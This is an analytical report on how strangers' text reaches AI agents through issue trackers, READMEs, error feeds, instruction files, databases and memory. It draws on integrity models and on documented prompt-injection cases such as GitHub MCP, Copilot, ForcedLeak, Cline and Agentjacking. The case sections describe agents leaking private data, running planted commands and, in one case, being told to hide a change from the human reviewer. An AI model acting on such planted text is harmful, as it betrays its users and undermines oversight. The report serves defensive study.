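# When AI agents read what strangers can write: untrusted sources, and what defences against vandalism and spam can teach

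## Why does it matter who can write what an agent reads?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls tools, reads what they return, and continues until the task is done. A tool is a function or service outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a command that edits files. People use agents to write software, answer customers and look things up, and most of these tasks require the agent to read text that its user did not write.

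Much of the text an agent reads comes from places that almost anyone can add to, such as web pages, documentation, error logs, support tickets and public bug trackers. In this report, a *stranger* is anyone who can put text into a source without approval from the agent's user or operator, and an *open-write source* is one that accepts such text.

Suppose a software project has an agent sort its bug reports. Each morning the agent reads the new reports and the comments under them, labels each report by severity, closes duplicates and posts comments asking for missing details, all in the project's name. It can also read the project's repositories, some of them private, because it looks up the faulty code. Anyone with a free account can file a report. A stranger can therefore send text to a program that has the maintainers' permissions, and a language model may treat any text it reads as a request.

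### How text reaches the model

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Some agents then retrieve documents from a search index or database for the model to use. The model may reason about a plan. It writes a tool call (the name of a tool plus the values to pass to it), and ordinary software around the model executes that call. The result goes into the model's context, the running text from which it produces its next step, and the loop starts again from retrieval.

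A conventional program receives different inputs through separate channels, but an agent's model processes everything in its context as one sequence, with short markers to show where the developer's text ends and the user's text or a tool result begins. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to this missing separation of privilege, which means that text from a tool can imitate text from the user, with nothing like an operating system's permissions to stop it from having the same effect. Developers can make the imitation less effective, sometimes much less, by training the model to favour the user or by putting a warning in the system prompt. The model may still act on the imitation, though, because no other software enforces that preference.

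Many agents get their tool results through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services such as the code host GitHub or the error tracker Sentry. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool result as a list of items returned by a server, the program that offers the tools. A text item is a string of characters. The server may annotate an item with its intended audience, priority and time of last change, but none of these annotations identifies the author. A server's designer can include the author's name in the text or in a structured field, but the protocol requires neither, and a stranger can imitate a name in the text by writing a similar line further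 down. The specification warns against untrusted servers, but that is little help to the bug-sorting agent, because the server may belong to the code host and work perfectly while delivering a report from an account that someone opened an hour ago.

A human maintainer who reads the same report can tell more about who wrote it. The web page shows the account name outside the comment box, where the commenter cannot write, and one click shows that the account is new and has never contributed anything. If the comment asks for the contents of a private repository, the maintainer sees an odd request from a stranger and has no reason to mistake it for an instruction from the project's owner.

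People do much worse when they come in later and see only the agent's next step. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The programmer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a study of this kind of safeguard that Anthropic published in August 2026. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the participants refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. As Willison notes, confirmation fatigue explains part of the low refusal rate. Another reason may be that a permission prompt typically shows a command but not whose words led to it.

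### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls choosing it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it is a vulnerability in their own application.

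In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent is likely to read them, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker never touches the victim's conversation, whereas early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built themselves. In one case, text that human visitors to a web page could not see steered the Bing chat sidebar when it read the page.

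Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text in public for a search to retrieve, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for example by emailing a mailbox that a model processes. A bug report has elements of both, because the stranger submits it to the project's queue and then waits for the agent to read it on its morning round.

Recent models are far harder to redirect than the ones Greshake and colleagues attacked. In July 2026 an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios for Anthropic, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, a programming agent, with its automatic checks switched on. Willison, who reports the result, wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack he was not sure any such check could catch. A software package's documentation includes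 a step to download some model files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. To an agent, that step looks like any other installation instruction, and following those is a large part of a programming agent's work.

### Orders and false information

"Ignore every instruction in a tool result" would be a poor rule, because a bug report normally contains steps to reproduce the fault, and an agent asked to confirm the fault has to carry them out. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition of *instruction integrity*. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but a user who tells the agent to follow a recipe has authorised the steps in it, within the scope of that request. The maintainers' request therefore covers running the reproduction steps,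 but not posting a private file, even if that is one of the steps. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks of this kind, in which the agent has to rely on what it finds along the way, and that this makes defences that simply cut the agent off from its surroundings look better than they are.

Text can also do harm without containing instructions. Suppose a stranger falsely comments that a serious security flaw is a duplicate of one the project fixed last month, and the agent relies on the comment and closes the report. *Planted text*, meaning text that someone puts in a source to influence an agent, therefore covers false information as well as instructions.

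Qu and colleagues call the property that fails here *judgment integrity*, and they give it a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the agent's verdict. Let δ be an addition that does not change the correct answer, such as a sentence in a scientific paper that praises the paper. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such addition,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

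where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted δ into d. A reviewing agent that gives the paper a higher score because of the praise fails the test.

The formula suits flattery better than lies. Suppose three new accounts comment on a report of a minor bug, saying it destroyed their files. The agent should raise the bug's severity if they are telling the truth, but not if one person made up the story and posted it from all three accounts. The words are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading carefully. It might be able to tell from how old the accounts are, whether they have reported real bugs before, and whether a maintainer has reproduced the loss. A record of who wrote what is therefore useful even to an agent that never takes orders from strangers. Qu and colleagues point out that restricting tool calls does not solve this problem, because an agent can reach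 a distorted verdict without making any unauthorised calls.

### Two older ideas about integrity

An agent has *integrity* when only those entitled to shape its actions do so. Most published attacks target integrity, including those in 30 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Another 4 of those papers covered attacks on confidential data. Computer scientists were working on how to protect integrity decades before language models existed.

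A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes how Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, lost its billing records in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a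 capability for their output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not direct output there.

The bug-sorting agent is in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler received the file name in a known slot, so an engineer could tell which value came from the user. In an agent, a stranger's sentence can influence any value in any later tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) considers an attacker who "controls content, not code", and examines three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call with particular values is authorised. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

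Biba's rule starts with what a program may read. Kenneth Biba set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security at the time mostly concerned who could see secrets. Biba dealt with sabotage, and his list of threats already included one system feeding false data to another. In his *strict integrity policy*, every program s and every data object o has an integrity level, i(s) or i(o). A program may read an object only if the object is at least as trustworthy as the program, i(s) ≤ i(o), and may modify it only if the object is no more trustworthy than the program, i(o) ≤ i(s). Biba proved that under these rules information never passes from a lower level to a higher one. He also treated executing a file as a form of reading it, since a program obtains its instructions by reading them. With language models,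 reading is also a form of execution. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code.

MITRE acknowledged that the strict policy makes many objects unreadable. The bug-sorting agent, for example, could not open any report from the public. Biba also described two looser policies that fit agents well. Under the *low-water mark policy*, a program may read anything, but each reading sets its own level to the minimum of i(s) and i(o). The agent could read a stranger's report, but it could not then modify anything above the stranger's level until someone restarted it. Under the *ring policy*, reading does not lower the program's level, and the program itself has to validate what it reads. Most agents today run under something like the ring policy, with the model doing the validating. Information flow control, which labels data by origin and restricts where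 it may go, builds on the strict and low-water mark policies.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison coined the term *lethal trifecta* for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The bug-sorting agent has all three, because it can access private repositories, reads public reports, and can post public comments. Willison's example of a single tool that combined them was GitHub's own MCP server. More often, he argued, users combine the three themselves by mixing tools from different sources, which MCP encourages, and then no single vendor can protect them.

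His advice is to remove one of the three, and the easiest to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. In the description that Willison quotes, OpenAI cautions that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its behaviour or the accuracy of its answers. Cutting off outbound communication stops data theft but doesn't prevent these other harms. For example, an agent with no secrets to leak can still close a genuine security report because a stranger called it a duplicate.

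The following sections cover exposure to untrusted content, which is the hardest of the three to give up. An agent that sorts bug reports could do little of its job if it read only what the maintainers wrote. The degree of exposure varies, because sources differ in how easily a stranger can add text to them and in how much anyone can find out about that stranger.

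## Which of the sources agents use can strangers write to?

A *write path* is the route by which a stranger's text enters a source, along with any account or key the route requires. The bug-sorting agent's most obvious write path is the form for filing a new report, which requires a free account. The maintainers may never have thought about its other write paths. Some of the code the agent looks up comes from packages that outsiders wrote, and any notes it keeps from one morning to the next include things it read in the reports.

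Strangers can write to the sources agents use in three ways. Some sources are *open by design*, such as a public issue tracker, which exists to collect text from strangers. Others are *open as a side effect* of their main purpose. An error feed records crashes, but a crash record usually quotes the input that caused the crash, so anyone who can make the program fail can write to the feed. Strangers can also write to a source *indirectly*, when software copies their text into it. For example, a stranger fills in a form on a company's website, software copies the answers into the customer database, and months later an agent reads them as the company's own records. Researchers have hijacked agents in all three ways, using public GitHub issues, Sentry error events and a Salesforce web form respectively.

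### Open by design

Anyone can publish a web page, and nobody reviews it before an agent fetches it. The agent learns the page's address, which identifies the site but not who wrote a given sentence. This matters most for comments, product reviews and forum answers, which visitors write but which appear under a well-known domain name. A search engine filters out some spam and ranks the remaining pages, but it returns titles and extracts written by the pages' own authors. On a wiki, visitors write the page itself. Most Wikipedia articles accept edits from people without an account, and changes usually appear at once. An agent that fetches an article gets the text without the edit history, which would show who added each line.

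GitHub calls an entry in a project's tracker an *issue* and a proposed change to its code a *pull request*. Anyone with a free account can open either. Maintainers review a pull request before they merge it, which protects the code but not an agent that helps with the review, because the agent reads the proposal before a maintainer has approved it. A closed issue stays in the tracker, so an agent can still find it in a search a year later.

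A README is the file that introduces a repository and explains how to install and run its code. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes developers who have agents set up a project by following its README. Whoever controls a repository controls its README, and anyone with a free account can create a repository. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when it finds certain agent configuration files there, but according to The Hacker News (2026) a README triggers no such question. The AI Now Institute exploited this in a 2026 demonstration in which a user asks an agent to check a third-party library for security problems. The agent follows testing instructions in the library's own files and runs the attacker's program.

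Anyone with a free account can also publish to package registries such as npm and PyPI, where programmers share reusable code. Installing a package puts its documentation, comments and error messages on the developer's machine, along with those of every package it depends on. Coding agents may also use documentation services, which index the documentation of many open-source libraries and return the passages that match a question. The service decides what to index, but the libraries' owners write the text, so a person who publishes a library can get a page into what looks to the agent like a reference work.

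A *skill* is a reusable set of instructions, often with scripts attached, that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Users download skills from public marketplaces. On 1 February 2026, Levi found nine malicious skills by a single publisher on ClawdHub, which Levi describes as the largest open marketplace for skills. Together they had about 6,880 downloads, though downloads do not show how many agents used them. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that malicious skills are hard to spot because all skills consist of instructions, so a hostile one blends in unless the reader knows what the user is trying to achieve.

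Zhao and colleagues treat tool descriptions as a separate channel. An MCP server describes each of its tools, and the model reads these descriptions to decide when to call them, so a malicious server can influence the agent before it calls any tool. In their tests, models were much worse at resisting text planted in skills and tool descriptions than text planted in web pages.

Installing a package, skill or MCP server involves some approval, but the person installing it usually goes by its name and purpose without reading the text that comes with it. The publisher can also change that text in the next version.

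A stranger needs only an address to email an agent's user. *Trident* (2026), a design that keeps raw untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions, treats the sender recorded by the mail server as trusted and the body of the message as untrusted. Calendars are harder to classify. *Trident* gives the user's own calendar as an example of a source that an administrator may declare trusted if no attacker can write to it, but *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes editing a calendar entry among the things an attacker can do. Whether strangers can write to a particular calendar depends largely on whether it adds outsiders' invitations automatically.

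Support tickets and web forms accept text from any visitor, and the name on them is whatever the visitor typed. Shared documents are usually less open, since their owner decides who can edit. But many owners share a document through a link that lets anyone who has it edit, and an agent that reads the document gets all the editors' writing as one continuous text.

### Open as a side effect

A website that reports its visitors' errors to Sentry has to include a submission key in the code it sends to every browser. The key permits sending error events but not reading them. Anyone can copy it and submit an event with a message of their choice. Publishing the key was reasonable while only programmers read the events, because they would ignore a bizarre one.

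Strangers can write to ordinary server logs without a key. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) examined agents that read cloud logs and repair faults, and described how a stranger's text gets into the logs. A user enters a string that makes the application raise an exception, the exception message includes the string, and the logging service stores the message as an error. The attacker needs no cloud permissions. Shah also lists other routes, such as the output of a malicious package and contributions to an automated build.

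The log entry also includes a time, a severity level and the name of the service that failed. These details can all be accurate, but they describe the program that wrote the entry, not the person whose text appears in it. In Shah's tests, the model Devstral 2's stated reason for running a planted command was "The resolution is documented in the logs."

The browser's Downloads folder is a more surprising example of a source strangers can write to. Coding agents load an instruction file from the folder in which they start. This file is commonly named AGENTS.md, the name OpenAI's agent Codex looks for. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Claude Code reads its own CLAUDE.md and, since September 2026, has read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md. This is normal in a project folder, because the team wrote the file and the agent is supposed to follow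 it.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how an agent on a customer's machine tried to install `function-color`, a package from a known malware campaign. The company's software blocked the installation, and its staff traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, though nobody knew how the file had got there. It looked like ordinary engineering notes and contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own configuration.

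Forever's explanation is that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click or a request for permission, and can set the file's name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they have no such check for text files, which were harmless until agents began to follow instructions in them. The company reproduced the attack on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, from the visit to a web page to the running of the attacker's real package, and it reports that the attack also works on Claude Code. The test shows that a website could have planted the customer's file, but not that one did.

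Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Cornelißen points out that the company sells monitoring for agents and that no outsider has checked its figures. Forever's customers are companies, so the share of individual developers who run a coding agent in that folder could be far below half.

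An agent could ask before it follows an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, in a folder where browsers save files, much as Claude Code already asks about some configuration files. Forever therefore seems too quick to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed.

### Indirect paths

Strangers can get text into a company's customer database, because some of the company's software copies it there from web forms, emails and support tickets. Most companies would call the database an internal source, since only employees and the company's own software can write to it directly. The database may have a field that names the form, or it may not record where the text came from. Zhang and colleagues therefore class database records as untrusted if they originate outside the agent's own software, even when they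 arrive through a legitimate tool.

The same is true of the indexes from which agents retrieve documents. An index of a company's support history, for example, contains whatever customers wrote. Wang and colleagues class an agent's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as partially trusted. Most of the papers they reviewed treat this last class as trusted, which is right for retrieved documents only if someone controls what goes into the index.

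A dependency can also write to an instruction file. In April 2026 NVIDIA demonstrated this with a compromised Go library. During an ordinary build, the library detects that Codex is running and writes an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file contains instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave the change out of the agent's summary for the human reviewer. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that Codex loads such files before it starts work, applies them throughout the session and treats them as trusted.

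OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency. This is partly right, because a library that can write files during a build can usually do plenty of damage directly. But with an instruction file, the attacker can get the agent to make the change, so it appears in the project's history as the developer's work. The file also keeps influencing later sessions until someone deletes it.

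An agent's memory consists of notes that it writes in one session and loads in another. Strangers can't open the notes file, but their claims enter it when the agent summarises their comments. Suppose a stranger comments on Monday that another team now handles security reports about file uploads, and the agent records this as a fact about the project. On Thursday it closes a genuine report about file uploads because, according to its notes, the report belongs elsewhere. By then the commenter may have deleted the comment, and the note is in the agent's own words and names no author. Zhang and colleagues are particularly concerned with this kind of delay, in which planted text enters during one step and affects an action much later.

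The table shows the usual arrangement for each source. Individual services and customers may set stricter rules.

| Source | Who can write, and what it takes | What the agent learns about the author | Review before the agent reads | How long the text stays | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone; free hosting is enough | The site's address | None | Until the site's owner removes it | By design |
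| Web comments and reviews | Anyone, often with a free account | At most a display name within the page | Varies by site | Until the author or site removes it | By design |
| Search results | Anyone whose page the engine indexes | The page's address | Automatic spam filtering and ranking | Until the engine updates its index | By design |
| Wikis | On Wikipedia, anyone, mostly without an account | Nothing, unless it fetches the edit history | Mostly after publication | Until another editor removes it | By design |
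| Public issues and comments | Anyone with a free account | Account name, sometimes relation to the project | Usually none | Indefinitely, even after closing | By design |
| Pull requests | Anyone with a free account | Account name | None before the agent reads; human review before merging | Indefinitely, even after rejection | By design |
| READMEs | The repository's owner; anyone can own one | Nothing with the text itself | Up to the owner | Until the owner changes it; copies persist | By design |
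| Package registries | Anyone with a free account | Package name, sometimes the publisher | Mostly automatic scanning | Until removal; installed copies persist | By design |
| Documentation services | Anyone whose library the service indexes | Library name | Varies by service | Until the service updates its index | By design |
| Skill marketplaces | Anyone with a publisher's account | Skill name, sometimes the publisher | Varies by marketplace | Until the user removes the skill | By design |
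| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | Server name | The user approves the server, seldom the text | As long as the server stays connected | By design |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Sender's address | Spam filter | Until the user deletes it | By design |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address, if settings allow | Organiser's address | Spam filter, sometimes the user | Until the user deletes the event | By design |
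| Support tickets and web forms | Any visitor | Whatever the visitor typed | Usually none | As long as the company keeps records | By design |
| Shared documents | Invited people, or anyone with an editing link | Usually nothing about individual sentences | None | Until an editor removes it | By design |
| Error feeds | Anyone who copies the public key | Nothing reliable | None | Until the retention period ends | Side effect |
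| Server logs | Anyone who can make the application fail | Nothing; only the failing service's name | None | Until the retention period ends | Side effect |
| Instruction files in Downloads | Any website the user or agent visits | Nothing | None | Until the user deletes the file | Side effect |
| Instruction files in a project | Maintainers, and any code that runs on the machine | Nothing | Only if someone inspects the change | Every session until someone deletes the file | Indirect |
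| Customer databases and retrieval indexes | Anyone whose text the company's software copies | Rarely more than the name of a form or file | Usually none | Often years | Indirect |
| The agent's memory | Anyone whose text the agent summarises | Nothing, unless the agent noted it | None | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | Indirect |

### How much author information survives the trip

Some of the gaps in the third column are unavoidable, because a log doesn't record who typed the input it quotes. GitHub, however, stores when each account was opened and how many public repositories and followers it has. For each issue or comment, it also works out an *author association*, which is the author's relation to the project: owner, member, collaborator, contributor or none. A stranger cannot change this value through the text of a comment.

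GitHub's own MCP server passes on only part of this information. In an early version 1 release, its records for single issues, comments on issues and reviews of pull requests include both the account name and the author association. Its records for pull requests, comments on particular lines of code and entries in a list of issues give the account name but not the association, even though the pull request record has 25 fields. The bug-sorting agent starts each morning with the list of issues, so it first sees the new reports with nothing to show which came from colleagues. It can get the association by opening each issue separately.

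The server returns an account's creation date only when the agent asks about its own user. Its search for other users omits the date, so the agent can't use the server to check whether the person reporting a critical bug joined GitHub an hour ago. An agent that can run commands could ask GitHub directly, but it would have to think of doing so.

Each commit, a recorded change to a repository's code, includes an author's name and email address, which programmers set on their own machines and can set to anything. The server returns these details, along with the linked GitHub account if there is one.

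Much of the trimming is done to cut costs, because vendors charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes. GitHub, for example, replaced the server's full records for project boards with compact ones because the full versions used too many tokens. When developers choose which fields to keep, they can easily leave out one that matters only when a stranger is lying.

The user lpcox reported in *Missing author_association field in list_issues and pull request responses* that, because the association was missing, software that relied on it was treating an administrator's own issues as untrusted. In March 2026, lanxevo3 (2026) proposed a fix for the list of issues. The fix passed its tests, which used simulated answers, but a maintainer found that it would fail on the live service because it looked for the association in the wrong place. The maintainer agreed that the server ought to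 provide the data, and contributors were still revising the fix in June.

Human maintainers got better information that spring. GitHub (2026) announced in April that they could now see contributors' roles in the list of pull requests, before opening any. The server's developers were also working on the wider problem, and a release from May includes a component that attaches information flow labels to tool outputs (GitHub, 2026).

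### Tracing one agent's tools to their writers

The same maintainers use a typical coding agent to fix bugs. It has all three kinds of tool that Zhao and colleagues distinguish: native tools (such as reading files and running commands), skills, and MCP servers. It uses GitHub's server with the default tools, which cover the current user, repositories, issues, pull requests and other users (GitHub, 2025). It also has an error tracker and a documentation service. For each tool, the question is who could have written the text it returns, and which of those people the maintainers have least reason to trust.

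| What the agent does | What it reads | Least trusted writer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a session | The project's instruction file | Maintainers, or the author of any package whose code has run there |
| Reads a local file | The project's code and its installed packages | The author of any installed package |
| Runs the tests | Whatever the code prints | The author of any installed package |
| Fetches a web page | The page | Anyone |
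| Reads an issue or pull request | The text and its comments | Anyone with a free account |
| Reads a file on GitHub | A file from any repository it can access | Anyone with a free account |
| Looks up its own GitHub user | The user's profile | The user |
| Posts a comment | A confirmation with the comment's address | GitHub |
| Reads an error event | The error message and surrounding data | Anyone who visits the application |
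| Looks up documentation | Passages about a library | Anyone whose library the service indexes |
| Loads a skill | Instructions and scripts | The skill's publisher |
| Loads its memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The least trusted writer of anything it read before |

The row for files on GitHub is easy to get wrong. GitHub (2026) advertises the tool as working across any repository the user can access, which includes every public one, but the maintainers may think of it as a way to read their own code. The row for local files also changes if the agent checks out a pull request to test it, because the project folder then contains code, and perhaps a new AGENTS.md, from someone who may have only just joined GitHub.

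*Trident* treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator has declared that no attacker can write to it. Of the twelve rows, only the user's own profile and the confirmation of a posted comment clearly qualify as trusted by that standard, and neither helps an agent much with fixing a bug.

Biba's low-water mark policy gives a way to combine the rows. Let W(t) be the set of people whose text tool t can return, and i(w) the level of trust that the maintainers place in writer w. The level of the tool is that of its least trusted writer, and the level of a session is that of the lowest tool the agent has called:

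i(session) = min over all tools t called, and all writers w in W(t), of i(w).

Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to fix a crash in the upload page. The agent reads the error event, and its level falls to that of an anonymous visitor to the site, which is the lowest. It then searches the tracker for related issues, opens the code of an image-processing package and runs the tests, none of which can lower its level further. When the agent tries to edit the code, the policy would forbid the edit, even if honest people wrote everything it has read.

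The calculation is based only on who could have written something and ignores how likely they were to do it, so it treats a famous library's documentation much like a page that went up yesterday. It does show which restrictions would make a difference. Switching off the issue tools would not raise this session's level, because people without an account can still write to the error feed. The maintainers would have to remove or clean every source at the bottom level before the agent's edits could count as theirs alone.

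## What has happened when agents followed strangers' text?

Since May 2025, planted text has got agents to leak private data, change code and run commands. Seven cases are well documented. Security companies staged six as demonstrations, and most of those companies sell protection for agents, so the cases show what can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. The seventh, at the software company Cline, was a real attack, though nobody has proved how the attacker got in.

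### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that needed only a public issue. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. It planted instructions in an issue in the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, it asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus and was connected to the account through GitHub's MCP server. It found the issue, read the private repositories, and opened a pull request in the public one that let anyone read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

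The agent had the owner's access to every repository, a convenient and common setup. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant announced a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but says later in the same post that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem with a patch. That seems right insofar as the server delivered an issue and created a pull request, both on request. Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop the bug-sorting agent from looking up faulty code in the project's other repositories.

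### A backdoor in a translation request

GitHub's Copilot coding agent writes a pull request for any issue a maintainer assigns to it. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits attacked the agent through an issue on a small web application of its own. The issue, described in the firm's *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, asked for Spanish and French versions of the site. It also contained instructions that the model received but GitHub's web page did not display.

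Copilot added the translations and, as instructed, downloaded and ran a script. The script changed an address in the project's lock file, a long machine-written list of the exact packages it installs. The application would now install a tampered copy of a genuine package, and once the new version of the application was running, the attacker could send commands to its server.

Copilot had less authority than Invariant's agent. It could propose code but not merge it, and a firewall let it reach only approved sites. But those sites included GitHub's own file hosting, where anyone with an account can put a script. A human had to merge the code, but programmers rarely read lock files line by line. A human also had to assign the issue, but the agent could read the text that mattered and the maintainer could not, because the page hid it.

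Trail of Bits played both the attacker and the maintainer, so we can't tell from the demonstration how many real reviewers would have missed the change. Neither Trail of Bits nor Invariant reports a response from GitHub.

### A sales enquiry

In September 2025 Noma Security, another company that sells protection for agents, disclosed an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. An attacker could submit text through Web-to-Lead, a web form for potential customers that feeds a company's customer database. The form's description field had room for thousands of words.

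Noma put instructions in that field. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the new enquiry. The agent then looked up other customers' details and included them in the address of an image. Loading the image sent the details to the server named in the address.

Salesforce restricted which servers could receive such requests, but one allowed domain had expired, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce took back control of the domain and in September began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. This blocked the route Noma had used to get data out, but strangers can still write to the database through the form, and the agent still reads what they write.

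### The attack on Cline

Cline makes an open-source programming agent of the same name. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues, much like the bug-sorting agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run any command on the temporary machine where it worked. Its GitHub permissions looked modest, since it could read the repository and write to issues but not change the code.

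In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could get around those limits. Cline's workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could use the title to give the agent instructions, such as to install a package. Installing a package can run code from it. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed Khan's package in every attempt.

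The remaining steps involved no AI. GitHub keeps a cache, a store of files that a repository's automated jobs share, and code on the agent's machine could write to it. Cline's nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline's software, took files from the same cache. An attacker could therefore plant files in the cache, wait for the release job to use them, and steal the tokens.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. After five weeks without a useful answer, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

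On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a security company, recorded roughly 4,000 downloads.

Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that no malicious code reached anyone. StepSecurity considers the incident more serious, because OpenClaw kept running after users removed Cline's package and could have exposed cloud credentials on machines that build software. The attacker could have done far more damage, because until 9 February the same route also gave access to the tokens for Cline's editor extension. The company had recently celebrated five million installs.

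The attack, which certainly ended with the stolen token, probably began with text planted for the issue-sorting agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states as fact that the attacker got in through the agent, and adds that the attacker had come across Khan's test before Khan published anything. Several nightly release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that points to a tampered cache, but Khan says only that the agent is the most obvious way in and that it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline explains how an attacker could have exploited the agent but does not identify an issue that did so.

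Cline has not tried to repair the issue-sorting agent. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. It also says its release jobs no longer use the cache or long-lived npm tokens. The company concluded that its set-up had been "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands on its machine).

### Fake errors and blocked requests

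Strangers can use a site's public key to plant text in its Sentry error feed. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the attack "Agentjacking". Tenet, which sells security for agents, sent events containing a command that it presented as the recommended fix. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the event through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's permissions. An attacker could have used this access to get cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

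Tenet reports finding 2,388 exposed organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, specifies that these had valid keys that would accept a planted event. An organisation can have such a key without letting any agent read its errors, so an attacker may have been able to hijack only some of the 2,388 this way.

Tenet's other well-known figure is an 85% success rate, but published accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives it as the rate in controlled tests against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster puts it next to a statement that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, which makes it sound like a share of those targets. It can't be a share of the 2,388 exposed organisations, because that would be about 2,030, and Tenet mentions only about 100 agents that acted on its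 events.

Agentjacking was a demonstration, but it went beyond Tenet's own machines. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that Tenet got coding assistants at over 100 companies to run its test code, and that one of those companies was a technology firm in the Fortune 100. This is the best evidence in the case because other people had set up these agents for their own work. Muncaster and The Next Web both report that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

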